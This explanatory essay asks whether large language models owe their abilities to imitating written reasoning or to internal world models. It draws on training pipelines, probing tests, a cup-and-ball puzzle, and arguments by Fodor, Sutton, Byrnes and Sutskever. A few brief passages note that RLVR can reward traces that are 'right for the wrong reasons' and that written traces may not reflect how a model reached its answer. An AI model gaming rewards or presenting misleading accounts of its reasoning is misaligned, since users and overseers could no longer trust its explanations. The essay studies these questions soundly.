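# Do large language models get their abilities from recorded reasoning or from internal world models?

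## What the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers on examples to improve the predictions. Current models pass difficult examinations, write working software and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. On hard questions they usually write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. People write reasoning traces too, in textbooks and in worked solutions on the web, and models learn from both kinds.

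Researchers disagree about what a network has learned when it can do this. One view is that it has absorbed so much written-out reasoning that it can produce steps that stand in for reasoning. The other is that training has given it internal models of the things text describes, which it uses to reach its answers. Some researchers think this is a false choice.

The disagreement predates the current models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Researchers still disagree, even though models have improved. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus admits to "intellectual whiplash" after Apple researchers described an "illusion of thinking" and models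 then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### How developers make a current model

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage gives the network something different to learn from.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The network starts with random numbers, receives text, and has to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). After every batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers so that the network would have given the actual next tokens a higher probability. Nobody tells the network what the text is about. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI reports using 33 trillion tokens for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The result of pretraining is a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

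Some base models are now deliberately trained on reasoning traces, whereas earlier training data included, roughly speaking, only the traces people happened to have posted. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a pretraining corpus in which nearly 17% of the data is problem-solving with the reasoning written out. Much of it is synthetic, including traces for 250 million mathematics problems. The team did not check most of this material. They compared no mathematical solutions with reference answers and ran none of the generated code, because they treat every token as a separate lesson. On this view, a solution that contains "2+2=5" has one bad token, and the tokens around it are still good. *Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, describes a more gradual schedule, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly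 natural text followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data that deliberately include thinking traces.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but developers now choose the examples. For reasoning, each example contains a question, a trace and an answer, and a collection of these examples is called a reasoning-trace dataset. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, describe the purpose of this training as establishing a structured format for reasoning. In the account given by *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to state its claims in predictable places, where a program can find them, and a later stage works on whether the claims are true. Supervised fine-tuning can be large, and the largest *K2-Horizon* model went through 330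 billion tokens of it. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are together called imitative learning because both train a network to reproduce given text.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model no text to reproduce. Developers set problems whose answers a program can check, the model writes its own attempts, and each update makes the successful attempts more likely. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents RLVR as a close relative of the older method in its title, which trains a second network to score answers as people would. RLVR can do without that network, and in its simplest form the model learns only from whether each answer was right. A wrong method that happens to yield the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one, and *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that training can then reinforce reasoning traces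 that are "right for the wrong reasons".

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what RLVR does to a network as an open question. One obstacle is that pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to tell which stage of training produced which behaviour. To help with this problem, Ettinger and colleagues released RL-Zero, a variant that goes straight from the base model to RLVR and skips fine-tuning on traces. However, RL-Zero doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of traces, because its base model had already been trained on them during midtraining.

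Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes traces and the student is trained on them with supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-V4* uses a version in which the student writes its own attempts. More than ten specialist teachers assign probabilities to each possible next token in those attempts, and training moves the student's probabilities towards theirs. Each teacher had already been trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the student is partly imitating behaviour that the teachers learned by trial and error. Anyone who traces a model's abilities to "recorded reasoning" has to say whether the term includes teacher outputs learned in this way.

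### Reasoning proxies and world models

A reasoning proxy is a learned pattern that yields the right steps or answers on familiar problems without representing what makes them right. Mitchell gives an example from before large language models. A network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant tended to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in the training photographs. Linking rulers to malignancy was a heuristic, a narrow rule that is right in many cases but does not follow from the general rule of the domain. A reasoning proxy may consist of one such heuristic or a great many.

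Mitchell bases her account of world models on human understanding, which seems to depend on "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work". Such models capture causes and yield predictions. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. At the bottom is a look-up table, which only returns stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be later. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were five per cent heavier. The question "does it have a world model?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what is being modelled and which questions the model should help answer.

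A somewhat looser definition than Mitchell's suits experiments. It defines a world model as an internal representation of a domain's states and rules that the system uses to predict or decide. The domain may be as small as a board game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, speculate that in general-purpose systems one can hope to find only local world models, which work for some inputs but not others.

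"World model" also refers to systems that engineers deliberately build to generate video, such as OpenAI's Sora, or to let an artificial agent rehearse its actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) deals largely with these systems. The dispute about language models is over whether a world model forms inside a network without anyone designing it, and people often confuse the two uses.

### A ball under a cup

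A simple puzzle shows why right answers do not settle the dispute. Three cups stand in a row at positions A, B and C, with a ball under the cup at A. Someone swaps the cups at A and B, then those at B and C, then those at A and C. The ball moves from A to B, then to C, then back to A.

One kind of model tracks the ball by storing its location and updating it with each swap. Another kind has seen thousands of solutions to such puzzles and copies their form, with one line per swap, a cup's name at the end of each line, and then a conclusion. This second kind can also answer A, by using a shortcut. When three swaps use each of the three pairs once, their combined effect is always the same as that of the middle swap alone, wherever the ball starts. Here the middle swap is B-C, which leaves cup A untouched, so the ball ends under A, where it began. A network that had learned this rule would solve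 every puzzle of this type without tracking the ball.

If the puzzle adds a rule that every third swap is ignored, the swap of A and C no longer counts and the ball stays under C. A model that tracks the ball and applies the rule answers C, but one that copies the form of recorded reasoning may still write out the third swap and answer A.

A model that doesn't track the ball may also get the new puzzle right, perhaps because its training included puzzles with moves that do not count. And a model that does track the ball may get the puzzle wrong if it represents the ball's position well but updates that representation too rigidly.

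Written steps complicate the dispute further. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a network of the usual design does a fixed amount of computing in each pass, so it struggles with problems whose number of steps grows with the input. A model that writes out its steps can record its progress and continue from there. In the cup puzzle, writing "the ball is now under C" records the ball's location, so the network needs to keep very little of that information internally.

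### Four tests of a world model

A model's answers alone are ambiguous, so researchers look for other evidence. They use four kinds of tests, each more demanding than the one before.

The least demanding is that someone can read the state of the domain out of the network's activations, the numbers that pass through it while it works. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recover a stated fact from those numbers. Li and colleagues put the condition as an equation. Let *w* be the real situation, α(*w*) the text that reports it, *f*₁ the part of the network up to some layer, and *g* the probe. The network contains a world model if

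*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*),

where φ(*w*) is a simplified description of the situation. For the cups, φ(*w*) is just the letter of the cup with the ball.

The equation would be trivial without three restrictions. The probe must be simple, often no more than a weighted sum, because a complex probe might compute the ball's location itself. An equally simple probe must fail on the raw input, or the network has added nothing. The information must also be more than a copy of the output. In the cup puzzle, this last restriction rules out the ball's final position, which is the answer. The position after the second swap is better evidence, if the model answers without writing down its steps.

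A network may contain information it doesn't use, so the next test is to change the representation and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. In the cup example, researchers would overwrite "under C" with "under B" just before the last swap, which exchanges A and C. If the network uses this representation, its answer should change from A to B. Researchers have tried both reading and overwriting representations in Othello-GPT, a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello.

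Li and colleagues ask for little beyond this. Their definition does not require a network to simulate what an action would do. It is stricter than a test of behaviour, though, because they would not credit a program with a model of noughts and crosses if it predicted every board perfectly from a complete look-up table.

A world model must also be coherent. A network may hold many fragments of a domain that are each useful somewhere but contradict one another when combined. Quanta Magazine compares this to the blind men and the elephant, where each man touches one part and infers a different animal. The talk notes *AI World Models (Keyon Vafa)* describe a way to test for coherence. Vafa, an economist and computer scientist, and his colleagues trained a network on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each intersection is a state and each legal turn leads to another, so one can check whether the network's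 routes fit any single street map. In the cups example, swapping A and B twice changes nothing, so a network with a coherent model should continue exactly as if nobody had touched the cups.

The most demanding test is whether the model carries over to new tasks. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, asks whether a network that had learned Othello on the normal board could adapt to a ten-by-ten board. *General agents contain world models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of new task. In one, the goal is new but the world stays the same, as when someone asks which single swap would bring the ball to B. In the other, the world itself changes, as with a fourth cup or an ignored swap. The same paper cites an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal world model. The theorem gives transfer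 tests some theoretical support, but an experiment tries only a few changes, so the look-up table objection still applies even if the model succeeds.

Each of these tests can give a partial answer. Li and colleagues accept that a network may satisfy their equation only approximately and combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. Mitchell thinks people probably do the same.

### A source and a product

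The claim that a model learned from recorded reasoning is about the source of its training, while the claim that it has a world model is about what training produced. The title of Steven Byrnes's essay *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* is a claim about the source, and one could accept it in full without having any view about what the imitation left inside the network. Source and product can combine in four ways, and the cups example includes a case of each.

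| | Training produces reasoning proxies | Training produces a world model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model learns from traces** | It learns to write one line per swap with a plausible cup at the end | Following the ball turns out to be the best way to predict which cup the next line names |
| **The model learns from other text, or from rewards** | Rewards for right answers lead it to the middle-swap shortcut | Stories about hidden objects, or rewards on very varied puzzles, lead it to follow the ball |

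People who argue about imitation against world models usually have the top left and the bottom right in mind, but the top right deserves more attention. Training a network to predict the next cup's name in millions of correct solutions pushes it to represent where the ball is, because no short list of shortcuts will cover every solution. The bottom left shows that reinforcement learning can fail to produce understanding even though there is no text to copy. If the training puzzles all use each pair of cups once, the shortcut gets the full reward, so the reward doesn't favour tracking the ball.

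Practically all current models have learned from traces, so the dispute is over whether a model has learned little more than proxies from those traces.

### What each account predicts

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on solutions to the cup puzzle that keep the usual layout but name the wrong cups. This should do little harm if the model learns only the form from its traces. But if it learns from them how swaps move a ball, the false lines should teach it false rules and make its answers worse. *Style over Substance* (2025) describes a broadly similar experiment, with synthetic traces altered to lead to the wrong answer.

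But a small loss would not settle the matter. A defender of world models can reply that the model had already learned how cups and balls behave in pretraining, and that fine-tuning taught it only how to set out the work. The *K2-Horizon* argument about tokens also applies, because a trace with a wrong conclusion may be sound for most of its length. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing how much of the content the experimenters corrupted and what the model could do beforehand.

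Altering a familiar task separates the two views more clearly. If models rely on proxies, accuracy should drop when the rule about every third swap is added, and the model should answer A, which would be right for the ordinary puzzle. If the model has a usable world model, it should answer C, or at worst make scattered errors. The kind of error is therefore more informative than the error rate. The test's weakness is that a large enough set of heuristics may happen to handle the altered task too.

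Some tasks have rules that nobody states. Suppose the model watches several rounds of the cup game, sees where the ball turns up each time, and has to work out that every third swap does nothing. The proxy account predicts that the model will fall back on the ordinary game, or on whatever game looks most similar. The world-model account makes a less definite prediction than its defenders sometimes suggest, because a network might have a model of familiar games but be unable to build a model of a strange one from a few observations. Success would not refute the imitation account outright. People also write down how they investigate things, and a model can learn from those records how to form a guess and test it.

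### Degrees of novelty

All these predictions depend on how new a task is to the model, and newness is a matter of degree. If the test question or a near copy was in the training data, the model can answer by recall. Other questions are new but of a familiar type. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some kind with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need to reason to solve its next problem, while the second may need only something like muscle memory. Neither model has seen its next problem before, so a check for copied test questions would not flag either one.

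A benchmark labeled "out of distribution" can still resemble a large part of the model's pretraining data. Silvestri and Cetin, for instance, define the term relative to the prompts in their own fine-tuning step, which is reasonable for their purpose but does not rule out such overlap. One corpus alone contains hundreds of millions of synthetic problems, so few standard exercises can be unlike anything in the pretraining data.

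An altered task is more novel than a fresh exercise because the familiar method now gives a wrong answer, but the model is still told the new rule in words. A task with undisclosed rules goes further by omitting that description. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games that come without instructions.

Unsolved problems do not fit neatly at the far end of this range. The model cannot have copied a solution that nobody has written down, but the method may still be familiar, since open problems are sometimes solved with a known technique that no one had thought to apply. By contrast, an unfamiliar game can be easy for a person to play but unlike anything in the training text.

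## The case that models imitate recorded reasoning

In 2025, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 were new, the researcher James Fodor thought they were "matching and mimicking reasoning steps contained in their enormous training corpus" and combining those steps with the help of heuristics from reinforcement learning. He allowed that this could work better than guessing answers outright. But he saw nothing in the training to ensure that a model learns the structure of a problem, meaning the rules that make one step follow from another.

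Fodor worries that training rewards a model for predicting the next step of a trace or for reaching correct answers, and that a model can become good at either by using regularities unrelated to why a step is valid. He raised the same objection to the hope that models could improve themselves by solving new problems and training on the solutions whose answers are correct, since checking the answer doesn't check the steps.

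Fodor's best example is a 2023 experiment by Honghua Zhang and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. They trained BERT on logic puzzles, and it solved nearly all new puzzles generated by the same procedure. They then tested it on puzzles drawn from the same space by a different procedure. A person could not have seen any overall difference between the two sets, but BERT's accuracy dropped, falling close to chance on the harder puzzles, because it had been relying on statistical quirks of the first procedure.

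The experiment proves that a network can score almost perfectly using only a reasoning proxy, but not that a far larger model trained on worked solutions of every kind does the same. Fodor's argument supports the claim that "nothing ensures that the model learns the structure", but not the stronger claim that the model doesn't learn it. He expected high benchmark scores to carry over poorly to unfamiliar problems. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so his expectation needs an exception for at least that field.

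### Why a trace can look like thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that readers should give no weight to the impression that a reasoning model's trace shows somebody thinking. The trace is full of "hmm" and "wait a minute", which may make Fodor hard to believe. But models have learned from a great deal of human writing, so they may be imitating the "cultural routines" that people follow when they work something out on paper.

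Their main example is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its R1 model, which wrote "aha" partway through a solution as if it had suddenly seen something. A person says "aha" because something has changed in their head. The model, they argue, has no such lasting internal state, and its next pass differs from the last only in that the text now includes the word "aha". This is right about what persists between passes, but in the pass that produced the word, the network may have computed that its earlier approach was failing. A reader can't tell from the word alone whether it did.

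Kambhampati and colleagues also found in experiments that training on corrupted traces did surprisingly little harm. In another experiment, they looked at the length of traces, which people often take as a measure of effort. They trained small networks on mazes together with the written-out workings of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path, then tested a network on grids with no walls between start and goal. A* would need almost no work there, but the network often produced extremely long traces, in many cases continuing until it reached the length limit. It had learned what a search through a hard maze looks like and reproduced that pattern even when the grid required almost no search.

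Kambhampati and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as compiling a checker's signal into the model. Without RLVR, a developer could have a model propose many solutions and use a program to discard the bad ones. RLVR moves some of that testing into the model by making it more likely to propose solutions that would pass. The version DeepSeek used for R1 spreads the reward for a correct answer evenly over all the tokens of an attempt, whether or not they helped. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this makes it very similar to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. If they are right, even the reinforcement learning is partly imitation, because the model learns to copy its own successes.

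If the steps don't work as reasoning, something else must explain why models do better when they write them. The group offers a tentative idea. For a task *T* there may be some extra text *A* that makes the model *M* more likely to solve it:

P(*M*(*T* + *A*) solves *T*) > P(*M*(*T*) solves *T*).

Training on traces would then teach the model to write a suitable *A* itself. The inequality can hold even if *A* makes no sense to a person.

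Kambhampati and colleagues limit their claim to whether users can read a trace as an explanation of the answer, and they exempt research into how the tokens help the model. They do not argue that models lack understanding. Their claim is consistent with a network that tracks the ball under the cups internally while writing scratch work that doesn't reflect that tracking. Their argument also partly undercuts Fodor's, because if the content of the steps often does not lead to the answer, copying steps cannot be the whole reason that the answer is right.

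### Sutton on mimicry

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, denies that language models have world models. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to him that emulating trillions of tokens of internet text requires building one. Sutton answered that copying people's words is "not really to build a model of the world at all". In his view, language models copy people, who do have world models. A world model would let them predict what will happen, but they can only predict what a person would say.

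Patel objected that next-token prediction already involves making a guess and updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, and that the model never learns to predict how the world will respond to it. He added that a language model in use is never surprised in a way that matters, because unexpected events do not change it.

The second of these points is stronger than the first. Text records outcomes as well as opinions. A laboratory report describes what the mixture did, so training a network to predict that line also pushes it somewhat toward predicting the event, at least as people report it. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its mistakes after training, but that limits what it can learn later and doesn't settle what it already knows. Sutton also set mathematics apart in the interview. He said that working out the consequences of assumptions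 is closer to computation, and that a model can have the goal of finding a proof there.

In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a speech recorded in 2026, Sutton told an old joke about a reviewer who calls a piece of research both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this describes generative AI exactly. At each choice, a model may follow its training data and produce something good, because the people behind the data were good, or follow chance and produce something new. Sutton argues that discovery requires a system to vary its attempts, evaluate them and keep the best. A model that has only learned to imitate can produce variety but cannot evaluate it.

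The split between data and chance leaves out new answers that come from applying a learned rule. Suppose a network has learned from ordinary examples how a swap moves a ball, and it then gets a sequence of forty swaps that nobody has written down. Its answer would be new and correct without any randomness. Sutton could reply that applying a known rule is not novel in the sense that matters to science, though mathematicians count many results that follow from known rules as discoveries.

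Sutton makes large exceptions to his criticism. He credits AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code with finding things that are novel and good, and he grants that developers have extended some language models beyond imitation. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, models with search, verifiers or reinforcement learning can become part of genuine discovery systems. RLVR evaluates a model's attempts during training, and many models can run code or check a proof while they work. Sutton says his limitation applies to such systems only to the extent that they still rest on supervised learning. How far his criticism applies to a current model therefore depends on how much of its ability comes from imitation.

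### How much comes from imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in July 2026 that imitative learning accounts for most of what a finished model can do. If RLVR is the elephant in the room, he wrote, imitative learning is Mount Everest. He still thinks RLVR matters, since companies pay for it because it works. He also argues that distillation should count as reinforcement learning when one company trains a model on traces that another company's model learned to write through RLVR, even though the company using the traces is training by imitation.

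Byrnes's theoretical argument is that RLVR conveys far less information than imitative learning. Imitative learning corrects the network at every token, whereas in RLVR a model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer passed. That result carries at most one bit of information, and far less when it is predictable. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the result carries about 0.01 bits on average. Even if a 10,000-token attempt yields a full bit, RLVR conveys only a ten-thousandth as much information per token as ordinary text that yields one bit per token. Byrnes similarly estimates that if RLVR took half of all training compute, it might supply 0.01% of the information.

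Information is a poor measure of ability, though. A network that memorises football results takes in a lot of information without getting any better at proofs, while a good habit of checking one's work can be described in a few words and might improve almost everything. Byrnes accepted part of this criticism and changed the argument's heading, which had referred to contributions to capabilities, so that it referred to information content. He also suggested that RLVR would account for a similarly tiny share of the changes to the network's weights. That claim is less secure, because a single verdict raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt, so one bit can change a great many weights.

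Byrnes had seen a guess that RLVR takes 20% of training compute, and he thought the true share could be higher. He argued that companies spend so heavily on a method that teaches so little because it makes a small change they badly want. Imitation could make the same change with less compute, but only by copying a model that already has the skill, and a company at the frontier has no such model.

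Byrnes also cites as evidence that people can still read models' reasoning traces. Imitating human text produces readable traces. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer, so over time the wording should drift towards whatever helps the model most, readable or not. Current traces can be odd, but they are much closer to English than to random tokens. Byrnes infers that RLVR has not yet changed models very much.

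This fits with the warning from Kambhampati and colleagues, because the style of a trace can be good evidence of where the model learned to write even if it is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. But they also report that DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, and its traces mixed English and Chinese. The company then added training on curated traces, partly to stop the mixing, and by the group's account accuracy fell. Some of the readability in released models is therefore there because developers restored it, which weakens the inference. A trace in plain English may also use words in shifted senses or leave out most of the computation. Byrnes grants that a model can use some new abstractions while its traces stay legible. He argues only that if RLVR had transformed the model completely, its traces would have become illegible, as a mathematician's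 notes would be to the same person at fifteen.

Byrnes also points to studies in which base models, given enough attempts, could solve most of the problems that their RLVR-trained versions could. He warns against relying on these studies because they are old by the field's standards and used open models that were not at the frontier.

### The market for expert reasoning

Byrnes's last piece of evidence is that developers still pay people to write out expert reasoning. They would have little reason to do this if reinforcement learning could supply everything they need.

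The amounts spent are large but uncertain. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025, found "no good statistics" but cited rough estimates of more than $10 billion for that year, most of it from about five companies. Byrnes cites a much higher claim of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each company, which seems to include the cost of building reinforcement learning environments.

The sellers' revenues give firmer figures for 2026. Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers to produce training data and judge models' answers. It took in $614 million in the first half of the year, up 70% on a year earlier, according to a Chinese report on its finances, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. In November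 its chief executive announced $750 million of new investment at a $20 billion valuation, in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that a competitor, Handshake, was approaching $1 billion in annualized revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January.

Some of this money buys recorded reasoning. Surge AI sells ready-made datasets that distil thousands of hours of expert reasoning, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese investigation of the industry, reports that in China a record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task for around 10,000 yuan.

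The same investigation found that demand has moved from labelling towards tasks, environments and verifiers, which are used in reinforcement learning. A single job can serve both kinds of training. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor contractor who joined several hundred people in inventing questions for a chatbot, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what made the answer ideal. A developer can train a model to imitate the answers and use the lists to score the model's own attempts in fields where no program can check them. The contractors in The Information's report on Handshake grade answers that models have written, which is also closer to reinforcement learning than to imitation.

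Byrnes could not work out how much of the spending goes to traces and how much to rewards, and we can't tell from the revenue figures either. The totals give only an upper limit on what developers pay for traces. His modest conclusion that the amount is well above zero is safe, but we can't conclude from the totals that traces matter more than rewards. Spending on rewards may even account for most of the market's growth.

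### The calculation in bits

Byrnes also offers an illustration of how the credit might divide. Take a task that an untrained network, producing tokens at random, would complete with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Imitative learning raises the probability to 0.1%, and RLVR then raises it to 90%. One can measure each improvement in bits of selection, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success:

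bits = log₂(probability after ÷ probability before).

Imitation raises the probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻³, a factor of 10⁹⁷, which is about 322 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the factor). RLVR raises it by a further factor of 900, or about 10 bits. Imitation therefore accounts for about 97% of the total increase in bits.

Byrnes says he made these numbers up. The starting point matters most, and it depends heavily on the length of the answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random network has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing one particular 20-token answer. If the answer had 40 tokens, the chance would be 10⁻²⁰⁰, and imitation would get credit for about 654 bits, although the reasoning might be no harder. Many of those bits go towards producing English at all, so even a model that wrote fluent nonsense would have a good share of them.

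The calculation also treats all bits as equal. The last ten turn a system that fails 999 times in 1,000 into one that usually works, which may be what makes it useful to a user. Critics of Byrnes similarly argue that the bits that shape general reasoning, even if very few, could matter far more than the bits that store facts. Byrnes agrees that some bits matter more in practice, but replies that the earlier ones still explain how the model got near the answer at all.

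Adding up the two contributions also hides how one depends on the other. With a success rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, reinforcement learning would have no successes to reward, but at 0.1% some attempts succeed and training can begin. Patel made much the same argument to Sutton, describing imitation as a starting point that lets models get some answers right and then learn from experience. Sutton rejected this description, arguing that a model without a goal has no standard by which its starting beliefs could be right or wrong. RLVR does provide such a standard, at least for problems with checkable answers.

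### Learning by imitation and having only a proxy

Sutton and Byrnes agree that language models owe a great deal to imitation, but they draw opposite conclusions about what it produces. Byrnes accepts that a model can learn how a domain works from text. He says that a model trained by imitation ends up with a "whole giant new edifice of deep interconnected knowledge", and he thinks it gets this by absorbing the edifice that people had already built. He compares this with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In training runs of at most a few days, it surpassed what human players had learned over centuries. Byrnes sees nothing on that scale in the RLVR of today's language models, and he takes recent AI proofs to be small additions to human mathematics.

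The evidence from information, readable traces and spending bears only on the source of a model's abilities, and the claim that models have only proxies needs separate support. Fodor provides some with the BERT experiment, which shows that a proxy can be mistaken for competence. His other point, that training checks answers and ignores steps, applies to RLVR as much as to imitation, so it gives no reason to think that imitation is what leads to proxies. Only Sutton tries to infer what a model learns directly from the source of its abilities, and his argument works only if predicting what people write never requires a network to represent what they are writing about.

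Byrnes sees a different limit on imitation, which is that a model with fixed weights probably cannot reproduce long-term learning. A network could be trained to copy the moves of another program as that program learns an Atari game from scratch over a million steps. Byrnes doubts that the copy, once its weights were fixed, could keep improving as the original did, because the original improved by changing its own weights. Similarly, a language model may imitate someone who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and may imitate the same person after a month of study. But Byrnes thinks it cannot imitate the month of learning in a way that would extend to years spent building a field that nobody has written about.

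## The case that models build internal world models

Patel's argument to Sutton, that a network cannot emulate trillions of tokens without building a world model, is best known from Ilya Sutskever. In 2023 Patel suggested to Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that a model trained to predict what people write might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that a system can't be good at guessing the next token unless it has grasped "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

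The argument starts from the fact that text has causes. The last line of a worked cup puzzle names cup A because the ball ended there, and a witness statement depends on what the witness saw and doesn't want to admit. A network that captures more of these causes can predict more of the text. It can't do this by storing the text, which is far too large for its weights and doesn't include sentences that haven't been written yet. So it has to compress, and Sutskever argues that compressing the statistics of text requires modelling what in the world produces them. Training rewards better prediction, so it should push the network towards a model of those causes.

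Sutskever also thought that a network that had learned what makes people act as they do could go beyond imitation and extrapolate to a person with more insight than anyone alive. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He expected this extrapolation to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This extension is weaker than the main argument, because text contains little that could correct a wrong guess about a mind that has never existed.

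### Where heuristics predict almost as well

The argument is weakest where it moves from good prediction to a model of causes. Heuristics also improve prediction, and if a network has enough of them, a model of causes may add very little. Suppose that 99% of the cup puzzles in a collection use each pair of cups once, so the middle-swap shortcut solves them. On the remaining 1%, a network that has only the shortcut must guess among three cups, which adds about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of loss on the token that names the final cup. If a puzzle is 50 tokens long, learning to track the ball reduces the average loss by about 0.0003 bits per token. The network may learn something that improves prediction so little only very late in training, or never.

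*The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, describes the hope that larger networks would learn increasingly sophisticated heuristics and then, perhaps, at a certain scale, model the process that created the text. The argument from prediction doesn't establish what that scale is or guarantee that training will produce such a model. Nwadike and colleagues cite experiments in which the same kind of network, trained on the same data, learned either a brittle shortcut or a more structured representation, depending on the training settings.

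Defenders can reply that heuristics take a lot of memory to store, because each works in only a few places, while a rule for how swaps move things works in cup puzzles, card tricks and computer programs. The LessWrong essay *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes an infinite look-up table that imitates an agent in every possible situation, and notes that real models don't have the memory for one. That is a good reason to rule out the table, but a network with millions of heuristics is neither a table nor a full world model, and the argument doesn't show how close a given network is to either one.

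Learning a world model from text is also difficult because text records what happened, which is different from what would happen if someone intervened. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) draws this distinction for systems that learn to act. For example, hospital notes might show that patients on the strongest drug die most often, because doctors give it to the sickest. A network that learned this pattern would predict the notes well but be wrong about the drug's effect. Text is better than bare records because it also includes reports of controlled trials and explanations of this kind of mistake, but the network still has to learn from them, and the correlation is easier to learn.

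### A theorem about competent agents

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof makes no assumptions about how the agent was trained. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 seemed to show something similar, but Richens and colleagues object that its "model" could be a policy that takes the same action in every situation.

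The environment in the new theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. For example, suppose a machine swaps cups A and B on command, but its arm slips 30% of the time and leaves the ball where it was. The states are the ball's positions, and the command moves the ball from A to B with *P* = 0.7. A world model is a set of estimates *P̂* close to all the true probabilities. This definition requires more than the Othello-GPT probes test, because it covers the effects of actions as well as the current state.

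An agent receives a goal and a history of what has happened so far, and it picks an action without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, on every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ = 0.25 and the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, a competent agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

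From the choices of such an agent, one can calculate estimates whose errors satisfy

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The bound shrinks as goals get longer. For the cup machine and a perfect agent (δ = 0), it is about 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. For an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), it is also about 0.05 at depth 2,001. So even a rather unreliable agent must encode accurate probabilities if it stays somewhat competent over very long goals.

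Rare events are an exception. If an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about 0.003, or three times the probability, so the agent may treat the outcome as impossible.

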